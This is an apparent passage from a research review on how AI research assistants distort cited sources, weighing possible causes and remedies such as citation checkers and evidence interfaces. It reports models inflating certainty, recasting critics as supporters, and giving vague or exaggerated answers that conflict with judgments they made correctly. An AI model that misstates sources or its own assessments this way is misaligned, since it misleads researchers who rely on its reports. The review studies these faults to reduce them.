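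Rates of milder errors are even harder to compare. Medical auditors found minor errors in 7.8% of human citations, whereas Jeong's judges labelled 28–47% of machine citations "partly supported". The auditors recorded a minor error when they found an inconsistency, but Jeong's judges could choose "partly supported" when an abstract merely left something out. The gap therefore doesn't show that models omit several times as many qualifications as people do.

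The 45% for news assistants can't be fairly compared with the 16.9% for medical authors, which is an error rate per citing statement. At that rate, a passage with four citing statements would contain at least one error about 52% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The medical authors would then look worse than the assistants, but that conclusion is no more meaningful than the opposite one. A fair comparison would give people and assistants the same questions and sources, and have the same readers grade both sets of citations without knowing who wrote them.

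## Tests of whether human causes explain AI errors

Human authors misreport sources partly because they rely on other papers' descriptions of them, read only the abstract, repeat what people in their field already believe and misremember what they have read. Each cause suggests a prediction that researchers can test in AI assistants. If secondhand citing causes errors, an assistant should make more of them when its writing component works from notes than when it works from the sources. If reading only the abstract causes errors, an assistant should make fewer when it is given more of the text.

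Software should be easier to test than people, because researchers can log everything an agent reads and change what it reads while keeping everything else the same. Few researchers have done this. Most of the studies below compare stages or systems that differ in several ways at once, and most measure whether sources support the claims that cite them, rather than whether the author's position is represented correctly.

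### Writing from notes

The most detailed evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who traced errors from the searcher to the researcher to the orchestrator in three open-source agents. One of the agents, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

For each sampled sentence, a language model checked whether the component's own input supported it and whether the component had passed on the right citations. A component that accurately repeats an earlier mistake therefore passes. The method explains a faulty sentence in the final report by working backwards from the orchestrator until it reaches a component that fails the check. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time on 50 sentences from AI-Q.

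| System | Component | Sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (summary of several pages) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summary of one page) | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
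| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summary of one page) | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

The last column seems to contradict the prediction. If bad notes caused the errors, the errors should trace back to the searcher or the researcher, but in all three systems most trace back to the orchestrator.

However, about 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator, and 99% of those traced to MS-Agent's, were missing or incomplete citations, which don't misreport anyone's position. Hallucinations matter more here. Hirsch and colleagues define these as sentences that the component's input doesn't fully support. AI-Q's reports contained about 73 of them, of which about 60 began with the orchestrator and 13 with the researcher.

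The figure of 13 is probably too low, because the tracing stops at the first failure. If the researcher invents a detail and the orchestrator repeats it without a link, the method assigns the error only to the orchestrator.

Some errors did spread as we would expect from secondhand citing. In one case, AI-Q's searcher summarized several articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data that none of the articles mentions. The researcher repeated the invented commitment and attached links to the articles, and the orchestrator passed it on to readers as a sourced claim. In another case, the researcher invented a detailed procedure for a cloud computing service, including commands that aren't in the cited manual. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation, which made the invention harder to spot.

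The number of sources a component has to combine may matter more than the number of steps between the source and the report. TrajectoryKit runs the same small model at every stage, yet its mistake rate rises from 14.9% to 50.0% to 92.5% from one stage to the next. The method checks each component against its own input, so earlier mistakes don't accumulate in these rates. The later components make more mistakes because they have to merge material from many pages, which is harder. In MS-Agent, the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, made mistakes in only 0.9% of its single-page summaries, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made them in about half of its merged notes and chapters. Combining findings may also explain part of the human telephone effect.

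Hirsch and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by giving AI-Q's orchestrator raw excerpts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Precision, roughly the share of citations that help to support their sentence, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

This is weak support for the secondhand account, because the gain in recall is not much larger than the standard error of about 4 points on each figure. Recall also rose by the same amount, to 69.6%, when Hirsch and colleagues kept the notes but told the orchestrator not to use information that lacked a citation. Precision rose to 91.0%, a smaller gain than without the notes, so the notes may do some harm of their own. The test doesn't show whether either version preserved authors' positions better.

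### Citing one paper through another

Ai2 Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, can cite papers secondhand by design. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) explains that Asta extracts quotations from the passages it retrieves. It can then cite the quoted paper or any paper cited inside the quotation, using the latter's abstract. If a sentence quoted from Adeyemi's review cites Pell, Asta can cite Pell using that sentence and Pell's abstract, without the full text. This is still better than relying on Adeyemi alone.

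Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation, each twice. In 10 of the 20 reports, Asta cited more papers than it had listed as relevant. For one question, it listed 30 and cited 42. Citations taken from inside quotations would produce this pattern, but the study did not check whether Asta represented the papers correctly. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), a blog post about a similar tool, anecdotally describes citations that led to a passage paraphrasing another paper, which is the machine equivalent of a secondary quotation.

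A simple preference for reviews doesn't seem to explain the AI errors. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found that 38% of the articles the PubMed database returned were reviews, and that the AI tools retrieved nearly twice as many original articles as PubMed did.

AI agents that find original articles may still miss the relevant ones. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked seven deep research agents for the primary literature on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Experts had compiled a list of 19 such papers, and even the best agent missed about half of them. All 19 papers date from before 2005, so limited access may partly explain the omissions.

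No study appears to have counted how often AI assistants cite a review for a finding that came from another paper. Auditors could count these citations with the codebooks that medical researchers use to record secondary quotations by human authors.

### Reading only the abstract

Paywalls and copyright often prevent AI assistants from accessing full papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall (2026) tested whether abstracts state results more strongly than other parts of a paper. Thelwall used GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, to score the strength of the main claim from 1 to 10 in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 articles from eight journals.

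The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the journals, which cover fields such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare. The abstract scored highest in some journals and the conclusions in others. The three sections scored about the same in the humanities and social science journals, though the humanities sample had only 193 articles.

These scores suggest a risk in the input, but the study didn't test whether it leads to errors in summaries, because the model wrote none. The model also had the whole article each time, so the study didn't test a model that had only the abstract. Thelwall didn't compare the scores with human judgments, reasoning that a model's interpretation is what matters if models pass findings on to readers. That is reasonable, but a model that gives an abstract a high score may still copy its hedges faithfully. Providing the full text wouldn't necessarily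 remove the risk, because it would add both the cautious discussion and the conclusions, which can be as confident as the abstract.

A test with cancer trials shows that the tone of an abstract carries over into what models write. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts with *spin*, wording that favoured a treatment even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant. An earlier study had produced a neutral version of each. One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" the alternative, while the neutral version said it "was not more effective".

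Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had raised human experts' ratings in the earlier study. The models also rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three of them then rated the treatments from these rewrites alone, and gave scores 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original had spin. Spin affects these three models too, so the size of the difference is doubtful, but some of the spin clearly remained in the rewrites.

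Such a rewrite may still represent the author fairly. Someone who writes an abstract with spin wants readers to think well of the treatment, so a summary that gives that impression conveys the author's stance, even if the evidence is poor. The summary distorts that stance only if the author is more cautious in the rest of the paper, which an assistant can't check if it has only the abstract.

### Showing a model more of each source

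Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, ran the closest thing to a controlled test of partial reading. An agent built on Qwen3 4B, a model small enough for a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model received. A separate classifier checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, with these results:

| Characters per source | Support, using sources the agent retrieved | Support, using the correct sources |
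|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The "correct" sources are the ones that human authors cited when they wrote about the same question. Showing the model more text raised support in both columns, and a second classifier found slightly larger gains. With 1,500 characters, the model supported its claims about equally well whether or not it had the correct sources. Having them greatly increased how many of them the brief cited, but made little difference to whether the brief represented them accurately.

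The experiment supports the idea that reading too little causes errors, but it doesn't compare abstracts with full papers. Each excerpt starts at the beginning of the document, and an abstract alone often exceeds 1,000 characters. Most of the improvement came as excerpts grew from 400 to 800 characters, which probably still fell short of the end of the abstract. The collection also lacked the full text of 38% of its documents. In effect, Chaganti compared part of an abstract with most or all of one. Chaganti acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position in the paper.

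The result has other limits. Qwen3 4B is far weaker than the models behind commercial assistants, and 42% of its cited claims lacked support even with 1,500 characters per source. Chaganti also mentions an earlier study, WebCiteS, in which using full pages instead of selected snippets made citations worse.

*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that longer inputs always help. Models that wrote plain-language summaries of biomedical papers scored higher overall when prompted with abstracts than with full papers. The scores measure general summary quality, so they don't show which summaries better matched the authors' confidence.

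*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 24 models could reproduce 284 conclusions from 100 medical reviews when given the studies behind them. The models received the full text where it was freely available and the abstract otherwise. DeepSeek V3, among the best, matched 62% of the conclusions. Accuracy tended to fall as the input grew longer, and the models were less sceptical of weak studies than the reviewers had been. Judging a study's strength is the reviewer's job, so this failure could distort a summary of a whole field even if each author's position is reported accurately.

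*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their citations became less accurate as they searched more, even though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. This is compatible with Chaganti's result, because an agent that collects more sources may process less of each one. The paper recommends understanding sources in depth over covering more of them.

Full text helps an assistant find evidence. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested searches for papers on *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba. For claims whose evidence was missing from the abstract, adding sections of the full papers improved 47% of the searches and worsened 8%. This doesn't show whether an assistant then describes those papers more accurately. Testing that would require giving the same model the abstract and then the full paper, and comparing each summary with the author's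 position.

### Citing without reading

A model can also cite a paper without retrieving any of it, by generating the reference from its training. This is the extreme case of not reading, and the human account makes a correct prediction here.

*MagTrace* (2026) tested claims about magnetic order, the arrangement of atomic magnets in a material. It compared citations produced from memory, after a single search and by a full research agent. When a citation led to a real paper with an abstract, a judge decided whether the abstract supported or contradicted the claim. The abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of 122 citations from memory (17%), 65 of 1,274 after a single search (5%) and 36 of 550 from the full agent (7%).

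These are among the few figures that separate contradiction from missing support. Searching before writing cut the contradiction rate by more than half. The full agent's rate was slightly higher than the single search's, but the difference could easily be chance. The 5–7% rate may include contradictions that aren't inversions, such as a paper reporting a different kind of magnetic order from the one claimed.

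*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saglain, 2026) found a different error when models cited from memory. The models had to judge biomedical claims and cite papers by their PubMed numbers. Of the 335 numbers they gave from memory, 327 belonged to real papers, but a language-model judge rated only 3 of those papers relevant to the claim. With a search agent, 67% were relevant. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper, and the high share of real papers isn't evidence that the models remembered them. Most of the citations from memory can't have inverted an author's position, because the cited author had written about something else.

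A model that searches for sources doesn't necessarily use what it finds. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the inner workings of a model that retrieves sources and found that the process that attaches a citation can work independently of whether the statement came from the cited passage. Human authors do something similar when they write a sentence from memory and add a reference afterwards.

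### The direction of the errors

In research written by people, repeated citation can give a claim more authority than its evidence deserves, and authors cite critics of a popular idea as its supporters. If AI assistants share these tendencies, they should make claims sound more certain and lose criticism. On the whole, they do. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested overstated certainty more often than they understated it. Liu and colleagues found that models replaced criticism with support much more often than the reverse.

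Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that models also exaggerate how much earlier papers have established. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that had just passed peer review and appeared after the models' training. Six leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched earlier work to determine whether anyone had studied each question. They described a cited paper as fully or almost answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong, according to separate checks by GPT-6 Astra.

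One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with much more data about each user. This is overgeneralization, because the answer applies the findings to conditions the paper didn't test.

If human and AI errors lean in the same direction, that is only weak evidence that they share a cause. In Greenberg's case, a belief gained authority over years as authors cited some papers and ignored others, but a model can make a claim firmer in a single rewrite, with no other papers involved. Human citation doesn't always inflate certainty, either. In the irrigation literature, authors dropped qualifications about as often as they added them. When critics are cited as supporters, Letrud and Hernes blame authors who hadn't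 read or understood the critiques, but the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no particular critique to misread.

One ingredient of amplification, a preference for highly cited papers, also appears in AI models. Liu and colleagues found that models cite papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans choose for the same purpose. In the cardiology comparison, the articles ChatGPT-5 retrieved had a higher median citation count than those from any other tool. If a field already neglects papers that dispute a claim, as in Greenberg's case, an assistant with this preference will mostly find papers that support it.

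No one seems to have repeated Letrud and Hernes's study with AI assistants, though it would be simple. Researchers could ask an assistant for a paragraph on the Hawthorne effect and give it the three critiques from that study, sometimes in full and sometimes as titles only. If the errors come from not reading the papers, the assistant should cite the critiques as support for the effect mainly when it has only the titles.

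### Errors with the source in hand

Models changed the level of certainty in single sentences they had just been given, and one model reversed a comparison while correcting a student's grammar. Secondhand citing and partial reading give no reason to expect these errors, because the models had the whole text.

Saglain's experiment allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. The best search agent judged 62% of the biomedical claims correctly. When the models received the abstract containing the evidence, accuracy rose to between 79% and 86%. Finding the right source would therefore have removed about half of the errors. The experiment tested how well models judge claims, so the proportions may differ for errors in summarizing an author's stance.

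Human authors also make mistakes about texts they know, as the barely better scores for self-citations suggest. Misunderstanding is the obvious explanation in people, but Zyskind's results suggest a different cause in recent models. GPT-6 Astra's yes-or-no answers correctly classified 98% of the 40 questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8%. Most of the others acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having done most of it. The other five models had gaps of 30 to 62 percentage points between the two kinds of answer. Each model had the same papers for both, so a lack of reading can't explain the gap.

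The models also rejected 31 of their 34 exaggerated descriptions when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately. This is weaker evidence, because some of the improvement could come from reading more. The checks nearly always included the full text, which the models may not have used for their original answers.

Yun and colleagues found a similar mismatch with spin, which a model can recognize and still reproduce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract had spin 97% of the time, yet spin raised its ratings more than it had raised the experts'.

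Better models may not solve this. Zyskind compared 22 models that received the same papers and found that the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.65 with a public capability index) but also had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers (0.81). The second correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model that seldom recognizes an open question can't have a large gap. Two other limitations are that language models labelled the answers and that nearly all the questions concerned machine learning. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that misunderstanding is the main cause.

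### Other explanations

People sometimes bend a source towards what they already believe, but the models that Belem and colleagues tested didn't tend to strengthen the claims they endorsed. The rank correlation between a model's support for a claim and its change to the claim's certainty was about −0.1. A model's stated view of a claim may not reflect everything it learned in training, but the result counts against the simplest version of the idea that models distort sources to fit their beliefs.

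Models may change how certain a claim sounds because they have learned how certain each kind of text usually sounds. Science journalists favour confident statements, and models changed certainty most when they wrote as journalists. Radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and models changed X-ray reports less. But hedging is also normal in academic writing, so a model that follows genre habits should keep the hedges when it paraphrases a scientific finding, and the models often didn't.

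In preference training, developers train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident answers. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that a preference for firm wording emerged after such training. That study examined answers to questions, not rewriting. To test rewriting, researchers could have the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after preference training.

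Two results don't fit this explanation well. The full GPT-5.4, which presumably went through this kind of training, weakened twice as many claims as it strengthened when rewriting science as news. In Zyskind's experiment, the models turned clear judgments into vague answers, whereas a preference for confidence would do the opposite. They were vague only about open questions. When they had access to a paper that had already answered the question, in 88–100% of cases they said plainly that it had been answered. Perhaps training rewards whichever answer seems safer, and telling a researcher that an idea is new seems risky. This is speculation, but it would explain both the plain and the vague answers.

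**Gist-like compression.** A model that condenses a text could make the same errors as a person who remembers only its gist, such as keeping Pell's finding but dropping "in primary schools". This explanation fits the results on scope and certainty, except that models also inflate certainty even when they keep the text the same length. It also can't easily explain flattening, because an author's conclusion is part of the gist.

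Material a model remembers from training can also affect how it handles the text it is given. Zyskind gave models a question that no one had studied, with a list of papers that included one close match. Replacing the match with a less relevant paper made vague answers 47 percentage points less common when the model did not remember the missing paper, but only 14 points less common when it did. This resembles the human habit of relying on what one has read before. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's models remembered most of the missing papers and OpenAI's showed most of the improvement, so other differences between the two companies' models could have produced the pattern.

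The table sets the human causes beside the rival explanations.

| Mechanism | Prediction for AI assistants | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondhand citing | More errors when the writer works from notes | Hirsch and colleagues traced some errors to notes but most to the orchestrator. Replacing notes with excerpts raised precision by 6.5 points. | Partly supported; combining sources may matter more |
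| Citing reviews for primary findings | Assistants rely on reviews | AI tools retrieved more original articles than PubMed in cardiology | Not supported for searching, untested for citing |
| Reading only the abstract | Overconfidence when the full text is missing | Thelwall found the weakest claims in the discussion in six of eight journals. Chaganti raised support by showing more text, mostly within the abstract. | Plausible, but no direct test |
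| Citing without reading | More contradicted or irrelevant citations | In *MagTrace*, 17% of abstracts contradicted the claim when the model cited from memory, against 5–7% after searching | Supported |
| Amplification | Claims become firmer | Belem and colleagues found more inflation than deflation in most models | Direction fits, cause probably differs |
| Affirmative citing | Critics become supporters | Liu and colleagues found that models replaced criticism with support | Direction fits, untested on supplied critiques |
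| Prior belief | Models strengthen claims they endorse | Correlation of about −0.1 | Not supported |
| Genre habits | Certainty follows the norms of the genre | Most change in news, less in X-ray reports, but hedges lost in scientific paraphrases | Partly fits, no direct test |
| Preference training | Confident wording increases after training on ratings | Found in question answering, but Zyskind's models were vague about judgments they had made correctly | Unresolved |
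| Gist-like compression | The main claim survives and its limits disappear | Shorter outputs sound firmer, but inflation persists at equal length | Explains some inflation and overgeneralization, not flattening |

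## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to reduce distortion while a model writes, after it has written, or when someone reads the result. Instructions are the simplest remedy, but models told to preserve the level of certainty still changed it in about 40% of sentences. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a lower temperature helps. The remedies that follow are more complex. Most of their tests measured whether sources support claims or how people used a tool, so they give only indirect evidence that the remedies preserve authors' positions.

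### Checking a sentence after the model has written it

*SemanticCite* describes an open-source program that compares a citing sentence with the full text of its source. Suppose the program receives Pell's paper and the inverted sentence "Pell found that daily homework raises marks in primary school." It works in five steps:

1. A language model removes the reference and the author's name, leaving "Daily homework raises marks in primary school."
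2. The program cuts the paper into passages of 512 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
3. One search picks the 15 passages closest to the claim in meaning, and another picks the 15 with the best keyword matches.
4. A ranking model sorts the combined results and keeps the top three.
5. A language model reads the claim with those three passages and labels it supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. It adds an explanation and a confidence score.

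Pell's four sentences total about 350 characters, so they could all fit in one passage. The passage would then show that she rejects the claim, and the judge should label the citation "unsupported". That would catch the inversion, but a citation to an unrelated paper, such as one on school meals, would get the same label. The user has to read the explanation to find out whether Pell disagrees with the claim or never discussed it.

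Three passages contain at most about 1,500 characters, which may be too few to cover a long argument. If Pell had spent six pages on the case for homework before rejecting it, the passages most similar to "daily homework raises marks" might all come from those six pages. Neither search is likely to find a caveat such as "All our schools were in one county", because it shares no words with the claim it limits.

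When the judge does see the qualification, the label is still hard to predict. The paper illustrates three of its labels with sentences that all overstate their sources:

| Source | Citing sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise reduces the risk of heart disease by up to 50% in some studies, but results vary | Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction | Partially supported |
| Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive | Drinking coffee cures cancer | Unsupported |
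| The effect of vitamin D on osteoporosis varies with age, dose and initial deficiency | Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Uncertain |

An editor who wanted to find lost qualifications would therefore have to look through three of the four categories.

The first step creates a different problem by removing the author's name. "Pell argues that homework teaches children discipline" becomes "Homework teaches children discipline", so the judge no longer checks whether Pell holds that view and may accept the head teachers' opinion as support. Removing names makes sense for checking facts, but in view misattribution the name is the part that is wrong. It would be easy to test leaving the name in and asking whether the author endorses the claim, though flattening would probably pass with or without that change.

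The published test is weak evidence of how often the program is right. GPT-4.1 labelled 1,111 citations from eight disciplines, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models on most of them. On the 112 citations held back for testing, the two larger Qwen3 models chose the same label as GPT-4.1 about 66% of the time. No person labelled any of the citations, so this figure measures how well a small model imitates a large one. When each label counts equally, the score falls to about 50%, because the small models did worse on the rarer labels. The headline "weighted accuracy" of 84% gives partial credit for near misses.

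A strict citation checker can reject too many correct references to be useful. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recognize the correct references for sentences from computer science papers. Every reference it accepted was correct, but it rejected 83–84% of the correct ones when it had only abstracts, and 62–64% when it had the full text. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may be much better. But a checker with a similar error rate would raise far more false alarms than it found real errors, and an author would soon stop reading its warnings.

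Choi and colleagues therefore gave their agent, CiteGuard, a different task. It receives an excerpt with the citation removed and searches for the paper that belongs there. It can search the full text of papers and retrieve the sentences around the excerpt. On 130 excerpts, CiteGuard found the original reference 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, close to the 69.2% that people achieved. With GPT-4o, the figure was 45.1%, compared with 35.4% for an earlier agent using the same model.

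An author could use a citation agent such as CiteGuard to check a reference by comparing it with the agent's choice. A mismatch would be weak evidence of an error, since people given the same excerpts also missed the original reference three times in ten, and several papers may suit the same sentence. A match doesn't prove that the citation is accurate, because the agent is meant to choose what a human author would cite. Letrud and Hernes found that 404 of 613 articles citing a critique of the Hawthorne effect presented it as support for the effect. An agent that learned this habit would recommend the critique for a sentence supporting the effect, and its choice would be counted as correct. CiteGuard can help to find a missing reference, but it doesn't check whether a sentence accurately represents the cited author's position.

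### Constraining the model while it writes

Another remedy is to restrict the material a model can write from, instead of having it repair sentences afterwards. DeepSurvey, a system that produces survey articles, does this by reading each paper in full, making structured notes and assigning papers to sections before drafting. It also checks the citations after every paragraph and rewrites where it finds a fault. A further round of review then compares claims with the notes and source passages.

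Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, removed these parts one at a time. In the table, the first figure is the share of claims that their citations support, and the second is roughly the share of citations that help to support a claim:

| Version | Claims supported | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| Abstracts instead of notes on full texts | 60.0% | 52.9% |
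| No outline-driven writing or citation checks | 59.3% | 50.9% |
| No final refinement | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| Simple review-and-revise loop as refinement | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| Fixed database instead of following citations to find papers | 44.7% | 40.6% |

The full system beat the best of four earlier ones, which supported 50.3% of its claims, but it is uncertain how much the writing checks and the notes each contributed. The full system's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and most of the losses in the table are no larger than that. Only the change in how the system finds papers had an effect well above that variation. The simple revision loop scored slightly lower than no refinement. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that another round of rewriting will improve the citations.

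MiMo-V2.5 both wrote the surveys and judged them. When Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge instead, DeepSurvey's share of supported claims fell to 54.1%, though it still ranked first. With either judge, more than a third of DeepSurvey's claims lacked full support after all the checks.

The notes might preserve a position better than an abstract does, because they have separate entries for results and limitations. Pell's small secondary sample would go under limitations. But a sample note that Yang and colleagues print has no entry for views the author discusses and rejects, so a model writing from a note on Pell might attribute the head teachers' belief to Pell. An entry for rejected views would be easy to add.

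**Citation format.** While drafting, a model has to mark which paper each sentence cites. Some systems use a number or code, while DeepSurvey uses the paper's title. Yang and colleagues found that titles produced a substantially higher share of citations that software could match to a real paper than codes did. They suggest this is because a title indicates what the paper is about, whereas with codes the model has to keep track of which paper each one refers to. Titles also make the input much longer.

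This result is useful for preventing lost and invented references, but the test didn't measure whether the matched paper supported the sentence. A title often names a subject without giving the author's position. "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?" would keep Jones's article attached to the right topic but wouldn't stop a model from citing it as support for the effect. Adding a short statement of the author's conclusion to the marker would address that more directly. Researchers could test this by running the same drafting task with titles alone and with titles plus conclusions.

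**Quoting before writing.** A model could also copy the supporting passage first and write its sentence from that quotation. Recent tools can copy quotations almost perfectly in tests, and Hirsch and colleagues found that one agent's citations became somewhat more precise when it wrote from raw excerpts. Neither test measured whether the writing preserved the author's position.

An exact quotation can still mislead, as Pell's first sentence would on its own. Asking the model to extract both the passage it will use and the passage where the author states a conclusion would at least put any conflict between them in its context before it writes.

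**Penalizing changes of stance.** Developers could have a model write several versions of a sentence and keep the one whose stance is closest to the source's, a method called *reranking*. They could also use the same comparison as a penalty in training. Existing tools, including the certainty comparison of Belem and colleagues and the stance preservation rate, were built to measure distortion rather than reduce it. P3SUM, a summarizer steered by a classifier, comes closer to a trial, but it dealt with the political leaning of news articles and matched it only a little over half the time.

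Reranking requires a reliable verdict on each sentence, but the certainty judge is reliable mainly for averages over many pairs. The penalty on certainty could also train a model to be vague. "Pell studied daily homework," for example, would escape the penalty because it contains no finding that could sound too certain. To prevent this, the penalty would also have to apply whenever an author takes a side and the summary doesn't report it.

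### Showing readers the claim and the evidence

If neither the model nor the checker is reliable, the reader has to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. This is laborious with an ordinary citation, because the reader has to search the whole paper for the relevant passage. Two recent interfaces try to reduce this work, and their user studies had different results.

PaperTrail splits an assistant's answer into claims and matches them with claims that a model extracted from the papers beforehand. A side panel shows the paper's claims with supporting passages. Claims that appear in the answer are on green-blue cards, and relevant claims that the answer left out are on red cards.

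The red cards make PaperTrail one of the few tools that could reveal flattening. If the answer mentioned only that Pell had studied homework, a red card could show that she sees no case for it below the age of eleven. But the system prompts its model to make each claim understandable out of context, which is risky when the context shows whose claim it is. If the model shortened "Most head teachers believe that daily homework raises marks" to "Daily homework raises marks", the panel would present the belief as Pell's own.

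Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested the interface of the same name with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written from four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface, which linked sentences in the draft to passages in the papers, for the other. They had about 20 minutes for each.

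| Measure | Simple links | PaperTrail | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (1 = unedited) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in their own edits and the final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit its draft more. With the simple links, participants who trusted the model more tended to leave more of its text unchanged (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, there was almost no correlation (0.06).

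The study measured reliance by counting how many words people changed. Someone who corrected "does" to "may" in the one sentence that mattered would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing, and the measure ignored many common words. So the result shows that the participants' doubts didn't lead them to rewrite more, but it doesn't show that they left errors in place.

The participants' comments suggest why. More than half mentioned the shortage of time, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another, who hadn't read any of the papers, didn't believe everything in the answers but thought they were close enough for the task. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the interface and some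 who were put off by its slowness, though some people outside the study are presumably just as hurried.

Attribution Gradients, the second interface, focuses on one claim at a time. It gathers passages from all the papers cited in an answer and sorts them into supporting and contradicting evidence. It also separates a paper's own findings from those it attributes to other work. A reader can open a passage in the original document, or expand a passage that reports another study's finding to see excerpts from that study. This second option directly addresses secondhand citing, since a student who found Pell's result in Adeyemi's review could read Pell's own words without a separate search.

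Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, gave 15 graduate and medical students ten minutes to examine the evidence for a claim, then had them rewrite the claim from memory. Each student did this once with the new interface and once with a commercial chatbot that had the same papers loaded. A doctoral student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which interface the student had used for each. Faithfulness to the evidence averaged 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot, and factual correctness averaged 4.13 and 3.07. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

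People therefore did take different things from the sources with the new interface. They opened passages in the original papers a median of 20 times with it, but opened a median of two papers with the chatbot. Eight people's revised claims included evidence on both sides, and six of them wrote those claims with the new interface. One participant said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers had "funneled me into agreement".

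The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Kambhamettu and colleagues required everyone to rewrite a single claim, so nobody could accept it and move on. The NASA participants had a finished draft and four long papers, and were free to change very little, which is closer to how people use a research assistant at work. An interface can help people who have already decided to check a claim, but it may not get people to check in the first place.

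Attribution Gradients may also be less useful in daily use than in the trial. The researchers prepared the evidence in advance, partly by hand, because the software was too slow to run live. A reviewer who examined 113 passages judged every "contradicting" label correct and agreed with the software on 73.5% of supporting passages. The software was much less reliable at distinguishing first-hand from second-hand evidence. Only 36% of the passages it labelled as first-hand support contained original data or results, and another 40% contained arguments, synthesis or interpretation.

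The instructions for extracting evidence exclude opinions, speculation and weak evidence, so they would also remove much of Pell's position. They would usefully filter out the head teachers' belief, but they would also remove her opinion that "We see no case for it below the age of eleven", and perhaps her tentative remark about secondary schools. The reader would see her test results without her conclusion. Almost nothing might remain of a philosophical paper, where the argument is the contribution.

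### How often researchers check

Warnings and side panels only work if somebody acts on them, and so do checkers that leave the final decision to the user. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed researchers, most of them in artificial intelligence and computer security, about their habits. One question was how often they verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. The 84 people who answered divided as follows:

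| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Every single time | 57.1% |
| Most of the time | 23.8% |
| Only for critical claims | 16.7% |
| Rarely | 2.4% |

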